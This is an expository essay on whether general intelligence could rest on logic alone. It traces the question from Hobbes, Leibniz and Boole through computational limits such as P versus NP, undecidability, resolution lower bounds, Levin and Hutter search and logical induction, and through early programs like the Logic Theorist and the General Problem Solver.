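# Could general intelligence rest on logic alone, and what else would it need to know?

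## What would it mean for intelligence to rest on logic alone?

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems and find patterns across many subjects rather than just one. Philosophers, and later computer scientists, have argued for centuries over whether this ability has a core of universal rules and how much else a reasoner must know. They mean several different things by "logic" in these arguments.

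Suppose a physician reasons that a patient with a high fever has either a bacterial infection or influenza, that influenza would have produced a positive result on a certain test, and that the result was negative. The physician concludes that the infection is bacterial and that the patient should get an antibiotic. Without the medical words, the diagnosis has this form: P or Q; if Q then R; not R; therefore P. A mechanic can use the same form on a car that will not start. Either the starter motor has failed or the battery is flat. A flat battery would leave the headlights dark, but they are shining, so the starter motor has failed.

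Logic links the premises to the conclusion, but the premises themselves come from medicine: that these two causes are the only candidates, that the test detects influenza, and that antibiotics kill bacteria. In practice, each is only roughly true. Influenza tests miss some cases, and malaria can also cause a fever. If a premise is false, the reasoning is still valid, but the conclusion may be false.

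Even the short list of candidate causes depends on a scientific theory, the germ theory of disease. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, used germ theory as an example of a very general law that changed a whole science. Physicians who accept it look for a particular kind of cause, though many diseases have no such cause. A physician in 1750 could have reasoned with flawless logic and still not have had germ theory as a premise.

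### Deduction, induction and generality

The inference about the fever is a *deduction*, which means its conclusion must be true if its premises are. *Induction* is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and it can fail even when every premise is true. If a drug has cured each of the last two hundred patients who took it, a physician can reasonably expect it to cure the next one. But that patient may carry a resistant strain, and the drug may fail even though the record of two hundred cures is accurate. Physicians get most of their premises by this kind of induction, from trials, case records and laboratory work.

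A rule or method is *domain-general* if it works in any subject, as the form of argument above does. It is *domain-specific* if it works only in particular subjects or environments. For example, the fact that penicillin kills certain bacteria is domain-specific knowledge, which doesn't help a mechanic repair an engine.

People also apply these terms to whole systems. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes a contrast between humans, who are standard examples of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it despite being superhuman at calculation. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that most definitions of generality are close to tautologies, since they call humans general for being able to do what humans can do. Russell preferred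 to start from a task that machines already do well, such as the board game Go, and ask which of its restrictions one could lift, which makes generality a matter of degree. A Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules and chooses from a couple of hundred legal moves, whereas a physician sees little of what is happening inside the patient and has to learn many of the rules along the way.

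### Where the hope of a general reasoner came from

Aristotle set out forms of valid argument in the fourth century BC, but the idea that reasoning might be a kind of calculation gained ground much later. In the chapter "Of Reason and Science" in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined reason as "reckoning", the adding and subtracting of names. A reasoner adds two names to make a statement, two statements to make a syllogism (a short argument with two premises), and many syllogisms to make a demonstration. Hobbes thought people could reason this way in every subject where adding and subtracting have a place. Lawyers, for instance, add laws to facts to find which actions are right or wrong.

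Hobbes assigned knowledge of the facts to sense and memory, and did not think reckoning could replace it. He also held that a conclusion could be no more certain than its premises. He compared a reasoner who takes premises on trust to the head of a household who totals the bills without checking how the tradesmen arrived at each one or what the money is for, and so does no better than by trusting the accountants from the start.

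Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had a more ambitious plan. Leibniz, in *The True Method*, a draft of about 1677 that Lloyd Strickland translated in 2021, asked why mathematicians settle their disputes and other scholars do not. His answer was that mathematicians can test their reasoning cheaply, on paper, because they work with characters that stand for things and not with the things themselves. To check that 1,677 times 365 makes 612,105, nobody has to lay out 365 heaps of 1,677 stones. One can cast out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. The two factors reduce to 3 and 5, whose product, 15, reduces to 6, and 612,105 reduces to 6 as well. (A mismatch would prove an error, though a match does not prove that the answer is right.)

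Leibniz wanted characters that would express every thought as exactly as numerals express numbers. People who disagreed about medicine or politics could then say, "Let us calculate, Sir." But he held that calculation could settle only what follows from the given facts, and that "certain experiments are always needed to serve as a basis for reasoning". He gave the example of medicine, where a patient's symptoms and circumstances would often be too little for a certain diagnosis, but the method would always identify the most probable one, which Leibniz thought was the most that reason could do.

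Leibniz never finished the language, but a small part of his aim was achieved in 1854, when the English mathematician George Boole published an algebra of logic. Boole let letters stand for classes of things and wrote *xy* for the class of things that belong to both *x* and *y*. These letters obey nearly the same rules as in ordinary algebra, plus one special law, *xx* = *x*. For example, the things that are both sheep and sheep are the sheep. Among ordinary numbers, only 0 and 1 satisfy that law.

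In a slightly modernised version of his notation, let *m* be the patients with malaria, *p* the people who carry the malaria parasite, and *d* the people who need a drug against it. "Every patient with malaria carries the parasite" becomes *m* = *mp*, and "everyone who carries the parasite needs the drug" becomes *p* = *pd*. Substitution gives

*m* = *mp* = *m*(*pd*) = (*mp*)*d* = *md*,

so every patient with malaria needs the drug. The steps would be the same if the letters stood for sheep, mammals and animals.

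Boole believed that he was describing the laws of thought. He argued that the laws of nature come from induction and are at most highly probable, whereas a single example is enough to show that a law of logic is true. Burris (2022), in *Annotated Logic Chapters from Boole's Algebra of Logic*, judges that Boole offered no significant insight into how the mind works, but did develop procedures for turning premises into equations and equations into conclusions. Burris adds that the correct laws are much harder to find for more powerful systems of logic. Gottlob Frege's system seemed right when people tried it on common examples, until Bertrand Russell discovered that it contradicted itself.

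Newell and Simon took the idea from logic into artificial intelligence. Over twenty years they had written programs that solve problems, including the General Problem Solver, which kept its search method separate from the description of any particular problem. They traced their approach to the formal logic of Frege, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, in which a proof is a game played with meaningless tokens under fixed rules.

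Newell and Simon developed the notion of a *physical symbol system* from this and from the theory of computers. Such a system is a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. They also required that an expression be able to designate an object, meaning that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. The system must be able to carry out any process that an expression designates. A general-purpose computer is close to being such a system.

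Their *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" means action of the same scope as a human's, in which the system behaves in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false.

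Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about what kind of machine can be intelligent. It is compatible with the view that logic is not enough and that the machine must also know a great deal. The expressions in a symbol system can describe anything, including the whole of pharmacology, and Newell and Simon set no limit on how much of this knowledge a system would need. They also denied that there is any single "intelligence principle".

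### Three versions of the claim

The claim that intelligence rests on logic comes in three versions, which differ in what the reasoner may take from outside.

The strongest version of the claim is *logic without premises*, in which a reasoner solves problems using only the laws of logic. A physician who reasoned this way would need no medical training and would not have to look at the patient. Neither Hobbes nor Leibniz believed this about medicine. Much of the idea's appeal comes from mathematics, where, as Leibniz noticed, checking a result takes only ink and paper.

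The middle version is *logic with given premises*. The reasoner is given the facts and rules of a problem and works out what follows from them. In the fever example, it gets the textbook and the patient's chart and has to find a treatment. Leibniz's plan is of this kind, as is a program that is given the rules of Go and has to find a good move. The task can still be extremely hard, since premises that fit on one page may have consequences that nobody finds for centuries.

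*General learning from data* is the weakest version. The reasoner starts with fixed, subject-neutral rules of reasoning and learning, and uses them to acquire all its specific knowledge from experience. For example, it starts with no knowledge of medicine and learns by observing patients, trying treatments and keeping track of what happens. This version uses "logic" in a wide sense, because the rules must include some form of induction.

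A person can deny that logic without premises is enough for intelligence and still accept that a general method could learn from data. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward), holds roughly this view. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported a lecture in which Sutton described the agent he hopes to build as having a mind that is "general, domain-independent, contains nothing specific to the world". Its designers would build in as little human knowledge as possible. According to *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, the agent in his proposed design, Oak, gains its knowledge solely by observing, acting and receiving rewards. Such an agent could deduce nothing useful about fevers until it had dealt with some, but it would learn about them by the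 same rules it used for everything else.

The versions differ so much that an argument against one often doesn't apply to another. For example, one person might object that no amount of logic will reveal which drug kills the malaria parasite, and another might reply that a general learner could find out by running trials. Both may be right, because the first is arguing against logic without premises and the second is defending general learning from data. When the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2022 that intelligence draws on cause and effect and statistical regularities as well as logic, believers in a general core could agree or disagree depending on which version they held.

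Disputes about the word "general" go wrong in a similar way. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as an AI researcher at Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. LeCun argued that humans only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to search through the possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called this "just plain incorrect". As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he considers the human brain general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable (anything a computer program could work out),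 given enough time, memory and data.

LeCun was talking about how well people perform with the brains they have, and Hassabis about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources. Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They took universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis used the term, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task. They denied that humans have either. Even if the brain does approximate a universal computer, they argued, limits on memory, time and attention confine it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Hassabis had set those limits aside, so much of the remaining disagreement is over whether they should count in calling a system general. Neither side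 was defending logic without premises. Hassabis listed data among the things a general learner needs, and LeCun and his co-authors want AI systems to have strong assumptions about the world.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, put the question more usefully in 1975, when he asked what a program must know to behave intelligently in general. He wanted to separate this from the question of how a program searches for answers. His standard was that people should be able to give the program any problem they could give a person, as long as it was not too technical. The program would not have to solve every problem, but it should at least be able to follow a solution after being told only the facts specific to the case, and supply the general knowledge itself.

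His preliminary list of that general knowledge included facts about time, how situations persist and change, the effects of actions, physical objects, knowledge and goals. None of these are laws of logic or specific to medicine. A physician could tell such a program about the malaria parasite and the drug that kills it, but it would already need the general knowledge that a tablet works only after the patient swallows it, that the person in the bed this evening is the one who came in this morning, and that a test result cannot guide the treatment until somebody has read it.

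## What can deduction achieve without facts about the world?

An argument is valid if no possible situation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. Logicians make this exact by replacing situations with *models*. A model is a collection of objects plus an interpretation that fixes what each name and ordinary word applies to. "Malarial" may apply to any of the objects or to none, but "not", "and", "or" and "every" always keep their usual meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces the modern definition to Alfred Tarski, who in 1936 defined an argument as valid if its conclusion is true in every model where all its premises are true.

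A logically valid argument can't rely on facts contained in the meanings of its ordinary words, because it must hold whatever those words mean. One of the encyclopedia's examples is the inference from "this is water" to "this is H₂O". Whenever the premise is true, so is the conclusion, because all water is H₂O. But chemists had to discover that by experiment, so the inference is not logically valid unless we add their discovery as a premise.

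A reasoner with no premises can conclude only what is true in every model. "The patient has malaria or does not have malaria" is one such conclusion, but it is true of every patient, so it does not help diagnose this one. Logic alone does not even establish that two things exist, because some models contain a single object. Mathematicians therefore use axioms as premises.

In 1952 the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap built a theory of information on the idea that a statement has more content the fewer situations it is compatible with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* discusses this *inverse range principle*. A statement that is true in all situations rules out none of them, so it carries no information about which one is real.

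### The fever in symbols

Suppose a physician has to choose between two drugs for a patient with a fever. Let *M* stand for "the patient has malaria", *A* for "drug A will cure the patient" and *B* for "drug B will cure the patient". Each statement is either true or false, which makes eight possible situations. *A* and *B* are each true in four of them and false in the other four. Logic alone eliminates none of the eight, so the physician cannot deduce whether either drug will cure the patient, however long they think.

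We can now add two medical premises, one from a blood test and one from drug trials. Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

1. *M* (premise: the patient has malaria)
2. *M* → (*A* ∧ ¬*B*) (premise: if it is malaria, A will cure the patient and B will not)
3. *A* ∧ ¬*B* (from lines 1 and 2)
4. *A* (from line 3)

The physician has an answer after two steps of deduction. The first premise leaves four of the eight situations, those in which the patient has malaria. The second leaves only one, in which A works and B does not. Lines 3 and 4 are already true in that situation, so they rule out nothing more, and all the medical information comes from the premises.

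Philosophers have often concluded that deduction tells people nothing new. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* quotes a classic statement of this view, that no result of deduction "goes by one iota beyond the information already contained in the initial assumptions". D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, object that this fits badly with how hard deduction can be. If knowing the premises meant already knowing the conclusion, nobody would need a computer to find it. Deduction cannot tell a physician which situation is real if the premises leave several open, but it can show what the premises have already settled, which may be very hard to see.

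### How hard it is to find what follows

The most direct way to test an argument is to write every situation as a row of a *truth table* and look for a row where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Each new letter doubles the number of rows. The fever example has three letters, so it has eight rows. With 20 letters there are 1,048,576 rows, which a computer can check in an instant.

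A hospital planning thirty days of work for ten nurses would use 300 letters, one for each nurse on each day. With 300 letters there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. A machine that checked a billion billion rows a second would need more than 10⁵⁴ times the present age of the universe to check them all.

Truth tables are the crudest method. Modern programs called SAT solvers can discard huge blocks of rows after examining a few letters, and they often handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of letters. But they aren't guaranteed to be fast, and they fail on some much smaller problems.

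The question of P versus NP includes whether any method could be fast on every such problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding a roster that satisfies all the nurses' contracts is in NP because a finished roster is quick to check. Finding a counterexample to an argument in "and", "or" and "not" is also in NP, because a single row is quick to check. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a polynomial-time method for finding these counterexamples would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

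Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, which would mean no such method exists. Quanta Magazine's mathematics and AI column, *Transformation*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the question was still open, although AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved that two related classes, VP and VNP, are different. A proof that P equals NP might change little in practice, because it would not necessarily provide a method fast enough to use (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

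Truth tables work only for statements joined by words like "and" and "or". Most of medicine and mathematics also needs "every" and "some", as in "every patient with malaria carries some parasite". *First-order logic* handles these words, but it has infinitely many models, many of them infinitely large, so nobody can check them all one at a time.

Logicians found a way round this with formal proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth* distinguishes two ways to pick out the logical truths: as the sentences that are true under every interpretation, or as those that one can derive by the rules of a certain calculus. In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that for first-order logic the two give the same list. This is his *completeness theorem*, and it means that a short, fixed set of rules is enough to prove every valid argument in any subject. A computer that generates all possible proofs,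 one after another, will eventually reach a proof of any conclusion that follows from its premises. (Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem, of 1931, is about arithmetic. It shows that no consistent list of axioms that a program can write out will prove every truth about the whole numbers.)

However, if a conclusion does *not* follow, the computer may never establish that. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can correctly decide, for every argument in first-order logic, whether it is valid. The modern form of Turing's proof supposes that there is a checker that can always tell whether a given computer program will ever stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program,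 so no such checker can exist. But for any program, one can write a sentence of first-order logic that is valid exactly if the program stops. A test that worked for all sentences would therefore give us the impossible checker, so there can be no such test.

A reasoner trying to find out whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises in first-order logic may search for years without an answer. A proof might still turn up, or none might exist, and there is no general method for determining which.

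### A simple fact with a very long proof

Even when a problem is finite and a proof certainly exists, the proof can be too long to write down. The best-known example involves *resolution*, the rule of inference behind most SAT solvers. It combines two statements, such as "P or Q" and "not Q or R", into "P or R". To prove a conclusion, one assumes it is false and applies the rule until a contradiction appears.

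Resolution proves the first fever argument valid in three steps. P stands for a bacterial infection, Q for influenza and R for a positive influenza test. "P or Q" and "not Q or R" give "P or R". The test was negative, so "not R" reduces this to P, which contradicts the assumption "not P".

The *pigeonhole principle* is that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Testing it for eleven pigeons and ten holes takes 110 letters, each standing for a claim like "pigeon 3 is in hole 7". Eleven statements require every pigeon to be in some hole, and 550 more forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. Anyone who can count can see that these 561 statements cannot all be true.

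Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle with *n* holes needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps once *n* is large enough, where δ is a fixed positive number, so no polynomial can bound the length of the shortest proof. In lecture notes, Nordström and de Rezende (2023) explain the result through a courtroom game that Pavel Pudlák devised for a simpler proof.

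A defendant in this game claims to have fitted *n* + 1 pigeons into *n* holes. A forgetful prosecutor asks questions such as "Is pigeon 3 in hole 7?", and wins if the answers on record put two pigeons in one hole or leave a pigeon without a hole. The prosecutor follows an instruction book with a page for every record that could come up, giving the next move. Any resolution proof, read backwards from the contradiction, turns into such a book with at most about two pages for each line. A short proof would give a thin book, so to show that no short proof exists, it is enough to show that every book that always wins must be thick.

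The defendant's best strategy is partly random. Before the trial, the defendant secretly places *n*/4 pigeons in holes at random, and answers truthfully about them. For any other pigeon, the defendant answers "no" until half the holes are excluded, then secretly chooses a free one. Nordström and de Rezende show that to win, the prosecutor must at some point have detailed notes on at least *n*/4 pigeons at once. Any one page of notes that detailed agrees with only a tiny fraction of the possible secret placements, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. The book therefore needs exponentially many pages to cover all the placements.

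Haken also noted that the proofs have only polynomial length in *extended resolution*, which is the same system with the option of introducing new letters as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. With suitable abbreviations, a proof can reduce the problem for *n* holes to the one for *n* − 1 holes, and so on down to two pigeons and one hole. Both systems are general and contain no facts about pigeons, but only extended resolution is practical for this problem. A useful new concept can therefore save more work than any increase in computing speed, though someone must first find the right abbreviations.

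### The best case for a generic solver

Perhaps one program could find the right method for each problem by itself. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a way to do this for problems whose solutions are easy to check (Chedid, 2017, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*). His *universal search* runs every possible program at once and checks each one's output until an answer passes.

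A program that is *l* bits long gets a 2^(−*l*) share of the running time, so each extra bit halves its share. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simpler version in which the first program runs on every second step, the second program on every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1213121412131215.

If some program *p* can solve the problem, Levin's search can too, taking at most 2^(*l*) times as long as running *p* and checking its answer. That factor depends on the length of *p* and does not grow with the problem. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and by that standard Levin's search is as fast as the best specialised program for any problem of this kind. If P equals NP, people have had a polynomial-time method for finding nurses' rosters since 1973 without knowing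 it.

The constant factor is enormous. For a program of 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters, it is 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰. If that program ran in a millionth of a second, Levin's search would be guaranteed only to finish within about 40 million billion years. Most useful programs are far longer, which makes the factor even larger.

Marcus Hutter removed the large multiplying factor and the need for easily checked answers. His program starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow method that is known to be correct, and divides its time among three processes:

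- A tenth of the time goes to generating all possible proofs in order. Whenever one of them proves that some program always gives the specified answers within a certain time limit, that program goes on a list.
- Another tenth goes to calculating what those time limits are for the problem at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit found so far, for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on, with a switch to a better program whenever one turns up.

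Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about 2*n*³ operations by the schoolbook method. A cleverer method takes a constant multiple of *n*^2.81. If Hutter's program is given only the schoolbook method, it will find the cleverer one. For large enough tables, the program will take little more than five times as long as the cleverer method.

The general guarantee covers any program *p* that provably solves the problem within a provable time limit *t* on an input *x*. Hutter's program finishes within

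5 · *t*(*x*) + *d* · (time to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*,

where *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on *x*. Hutter restricts the comparison to programs with proofs because, for some problems, every program has a faster rival and there is no fastest one.

The time needed for the search is now in the constants *d* and *c*. The constant *d* is 40 × 2^(*l*), where *l* is now the combined length of the program and the formula for its time limit. If each is 100 bits long, *d* is about 6 × 10⁶¹. The constant *c* grows exponentially with the length of the proof that *p* is correct. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, *c* is at least roughly 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter calls his bounds for these constants "tremendous", and warns that the usual notation for comparing algorithms can be severely misleading because it omits them.

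These results support the middle version of the claim, logic with given premises. If the specification is complete, a single general program can in principle do nearly as well as any specialist. But knowledge of the subject still saves a vast amount of time. Knowing the first 50 bits of the right 100-bit program, for example, could cut the factor in Levin's search from 10³⁰ to 10¹⁵.

Neither program helps when the specification is missing. Hutter writes that the theorem is of no use for "poorly specified problems". The question "Which drug will cure this patient?" is poorly specified until somebody supplies the medical premises, because without them no calculation can check the answer.

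### Guessing ahead of the proofs

Levin's and Hutter's programs give no indication of the answer until they finish. Mathematicians often judge a conjecture likely or unlikely long before anyone proves or disproves it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, asked what would count as good judgement of this kind for a reasoner with limited time.

Ordinary probability theory is poorly suited to describing what deduction achieves, because it assumes that the reasoner has already worked out every logical consequence. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, because the digit could not be anything else. A reasoner who follows the rule must therefore be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating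 it.

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced these rules with a market. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as a prediction market for all logical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. A slow theorem prover publishes more theorems each day. The traders are computer programs that look at the prices and place orders. They must be *efficient*, meaning that the time a trader takes on day *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

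A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits are not. Its shares are valued under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof was published, make 50 cents on every further share. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If "P or Q" is a theorem, at least one of P and Q must be true, so ten shares in P at 20 cents and ten in Q at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

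A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it. If its prices never came to reflect some pattern that an efficient program could detect, a trader could use the pattern to make unlimited money. The prices in a market that meets the criterion must therefore come to reflect all such patterns.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices by constructing one. One part, TradingFirm, combines the efficient traders into one trader, adding new ones each day. It assigns each a range of budgets that limit its losses, and gives less weight to traders added later. If any one of them could exploit the market, so could the combined trader. The other part, MarketMaker, sets the prices. On day *n* it searches lists of prices until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain no more than 1/2^*n* dollars, whichever sentences turn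 out to be true. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1, the gains can never add up to more than $1. Therefore neither the combined trader nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

For this to work, suitable prices must always exist, and a trader that changed its orders abruptly could prevent that. For example, a sentence might amount to "my price is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents it is true and worth buying, and at 50 cents or more it is false and worth selling. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. If a trader buys at some prices and sells at others, there is then a price in between at which it does neither.

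They derived many guarantees from this single criterion. The price of each sentence converges, and in the limit the prices obey all the laws of probability and every theorem is priced at $1. Prices can also become accurate long before proofs are available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and each new input takes ten times as long to run as the last. The only way to prove what happens on the *n*th input may be to run the program, which soon takes millions of years. Even so, the price on day *n* of "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

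The market's prices are also sensible for facts that have no detectable pattern. If no efficient program can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

But nearly all these guarantees are about the long run, and nobody can calculate in general how long that is. Suppose somebody had a formula for how many days the price of any given theorem takes to rise above 99 cents, or above any other level short of a dollar. The price of an unprovable sentence always ends up below some such level and stays there. So anyone with the formula could tell whether any given sentence had a proof by waiting the right number of days and looking at the prices, and Church and Turing showed that no method can do this for every sentence.

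The method is also extremely wasteful, because it finds patterns by going through all efficient traders, and prices by going through all possible price lists. It cannot be directed at a single conjecture of interest. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and left open whether a version with much simpler traders would be useful in a narrow field.

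They also pointed out that the sentences do not have to be about mathematics. Some could describe the pixels in a webcam's image. If the camera supplied data on which of these were true, the same program would learn to predict the camera's images. Without the camera, it could run forever and still not determine whether a coin in the next room had landed heads.

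## What did the early general problem solvers need to be told?

In the 1950s, programmers began building machines to solve problems by general methods. The information they had to type in by hand is a good measure of how much such methods need.

The first of these programs, the Logic Theorist, was nearly a test of logic without premises. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, designed it in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems they chose contain only letters and words like "not", "or" and "implies". These theorems are true in every possible situation, so the program needed no facts about the world to prove them.

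It did need five axioms, such as "(p or p) implies p", and a definition of "p implies q" as "not-p or q". That axiom and the definition are enough to prove the chapter's first theorem, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". Replacing p with not-p in the axiom gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". By the definition, "not-p or not-p" means "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

When no substitution of this kind worked, the program reasoned backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it looked for a known theorem "A implies B" and tried to prove "B implies C", or looked for a known theorem "B implies C" and tried to prove "A implies B".

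Newell, Shaw and Simon tried the program on the 52 theorems that open the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and it proved 38 of them. It could use every earlier theorem in the book, even those it had failed to prove. For one later theorem, it found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's, which delighted Russell. The first version of the program existed only on paper, and Newell and Simon tested it by having Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students act as the parts of a computer. Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, describe running that version on a machine, probably for the first time. After Moews fixed several faults, including one that made it loop forever, it proved 40 of the 52 theorems.

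One of the theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program failed to prove was "p or not-not-not-p". A two-row truth table is enough to check this theorem, but Newell, Shaw and Simon worked out that their program could never prove it, because no combination of its methods produces a proof. The program had all the premises it needed and lacked only a suitable method.

### The General Problem Solver

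In a paper printed in Computers and Automation (1959), Newell, Shaw and Simon described the General Problem Solver (GPS), a successor to their Logic Theorist. They admitted that the Logic Theorist's methods were closely tied to symbolic logic. For GPS, they asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and built the program around methods that seemed to work in other subjects too.

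GPS deals with *objects*, which are the states a problem can be in, and *operators*, which are actions that turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. A *difference* is a respect in which the present object is unlike the desired one. The program's main method, *means-ends analysis*, has four steps:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick the most difficult difference.
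2. Find an operator that can reduce that difference.
3. Apply the operator if its conditions hold. If they do not, make them a new goal and return to step 1.
4. Compare the result with the original goal, and repeat until no difference is left.

Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop to ask for one. To avoid looping, the General Problem Solver (GPS) rejects a new goal if the difference it involves is no easier to reduce than the one it is meant to help reduce.

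The Tower of Hanoi shows how much of this a programmer has to prepare. The puzzle has three pegs and three disks of different sizes, stacked on peg 1 with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to peg 3, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. Before GPS can start, the programmer must give it everything in this table.

| Item the programmer supplies | In the three-disk puzzle |
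|---|---|
| Objects | Every arrangement of three disks on three pegs |
| Sizes | Small is less than medium, which is less than large |
| Operator | Move a disk to another peg |
| Conditions for the operator | No smaller disk is on the disk's own peg or on the target peg |
| Start and goal | All disks on peg 1; all disks on peg 3 |
| Differences | The small, medium or large disk is on the wrong peg |
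| Table of connections | To correct a disk's position, move that disk |
| Ordering of differences | The large disk is hardest, then the medium, then the small |

The sizes of the disks are easy to overlook. The online tutorial *Solving Tower of Hanoi with General Problem Solver* points out that a computer cannot work them out from names like "small disk".

GPS begins with the hardest difference: the large disk is on peg 1 and should be on peg 3. It cannot move yet, because the other two disks are on top of it, and both must go to peg 2. The harder of those two is the medium disk, which cannot move to peg 2 until the small disk is on peg 3. The small disk is free, so the moves can begin:

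1. Small disk to peg 3.
2. Medium disk to peg 2.
3. Small disk to peg 2.
4. Large disk to peg 3.
5. Small disk to peg 1.
6. Medium disk to peg 3.
7. Small disk to peg 3.

GPS solves the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible, with no false starts, largely because the programmer ordered the differences by difficulty. If the programmer had reversed the order, so that the small disk counted as hardest, GPS would move the small disk to peg 3 and then try to move the medium disk there. This would require moving the small disk out of the way, but GPS would reject that goal because it now counts as harder than the one it serves. The program would get stuck after one move, even though it still had the complete rules of the puzzle.

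The programmer also decides what to leave out. *G.P.S. (continued)* (Rapaport, 2001) reproduces a 1971 textbook's full specification of a task in which a monkey has to stand on a box to reach some bananas. The floor consists of exactly three places, and the monkey can only walk, push the box, climb it and take the bananas. The specification leaves out the colour of the walls and the weight of the box. Unlike a real monkey, GPS doesn't have to discover that the box matters, because the specification includes hardly anything else.

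Newell, Shaw and Simon were open about what GPS had to be told. They called it general because the same methods could derive a formula in logic and prove that (tan *x* + cot *x*) sin *x* cos *x* = 1. They hoped to make the program do more of the preparation itself. They thought it would not be hard to write a program that worked out the table of connections by comparing what goes into each operator with what comes out. GPS would also have to learn special tricks for each subject, such as turning everything in trigonometry into sines and cosines.

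Ten years later George Ernst and Newell published the book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). They gave the program eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, the monkey problem, symbolic integration, parsing sentences and continuing series of letters. Another was the puzzle of crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. No such route exists, but GPS could not prove this; it could only fail to find one.

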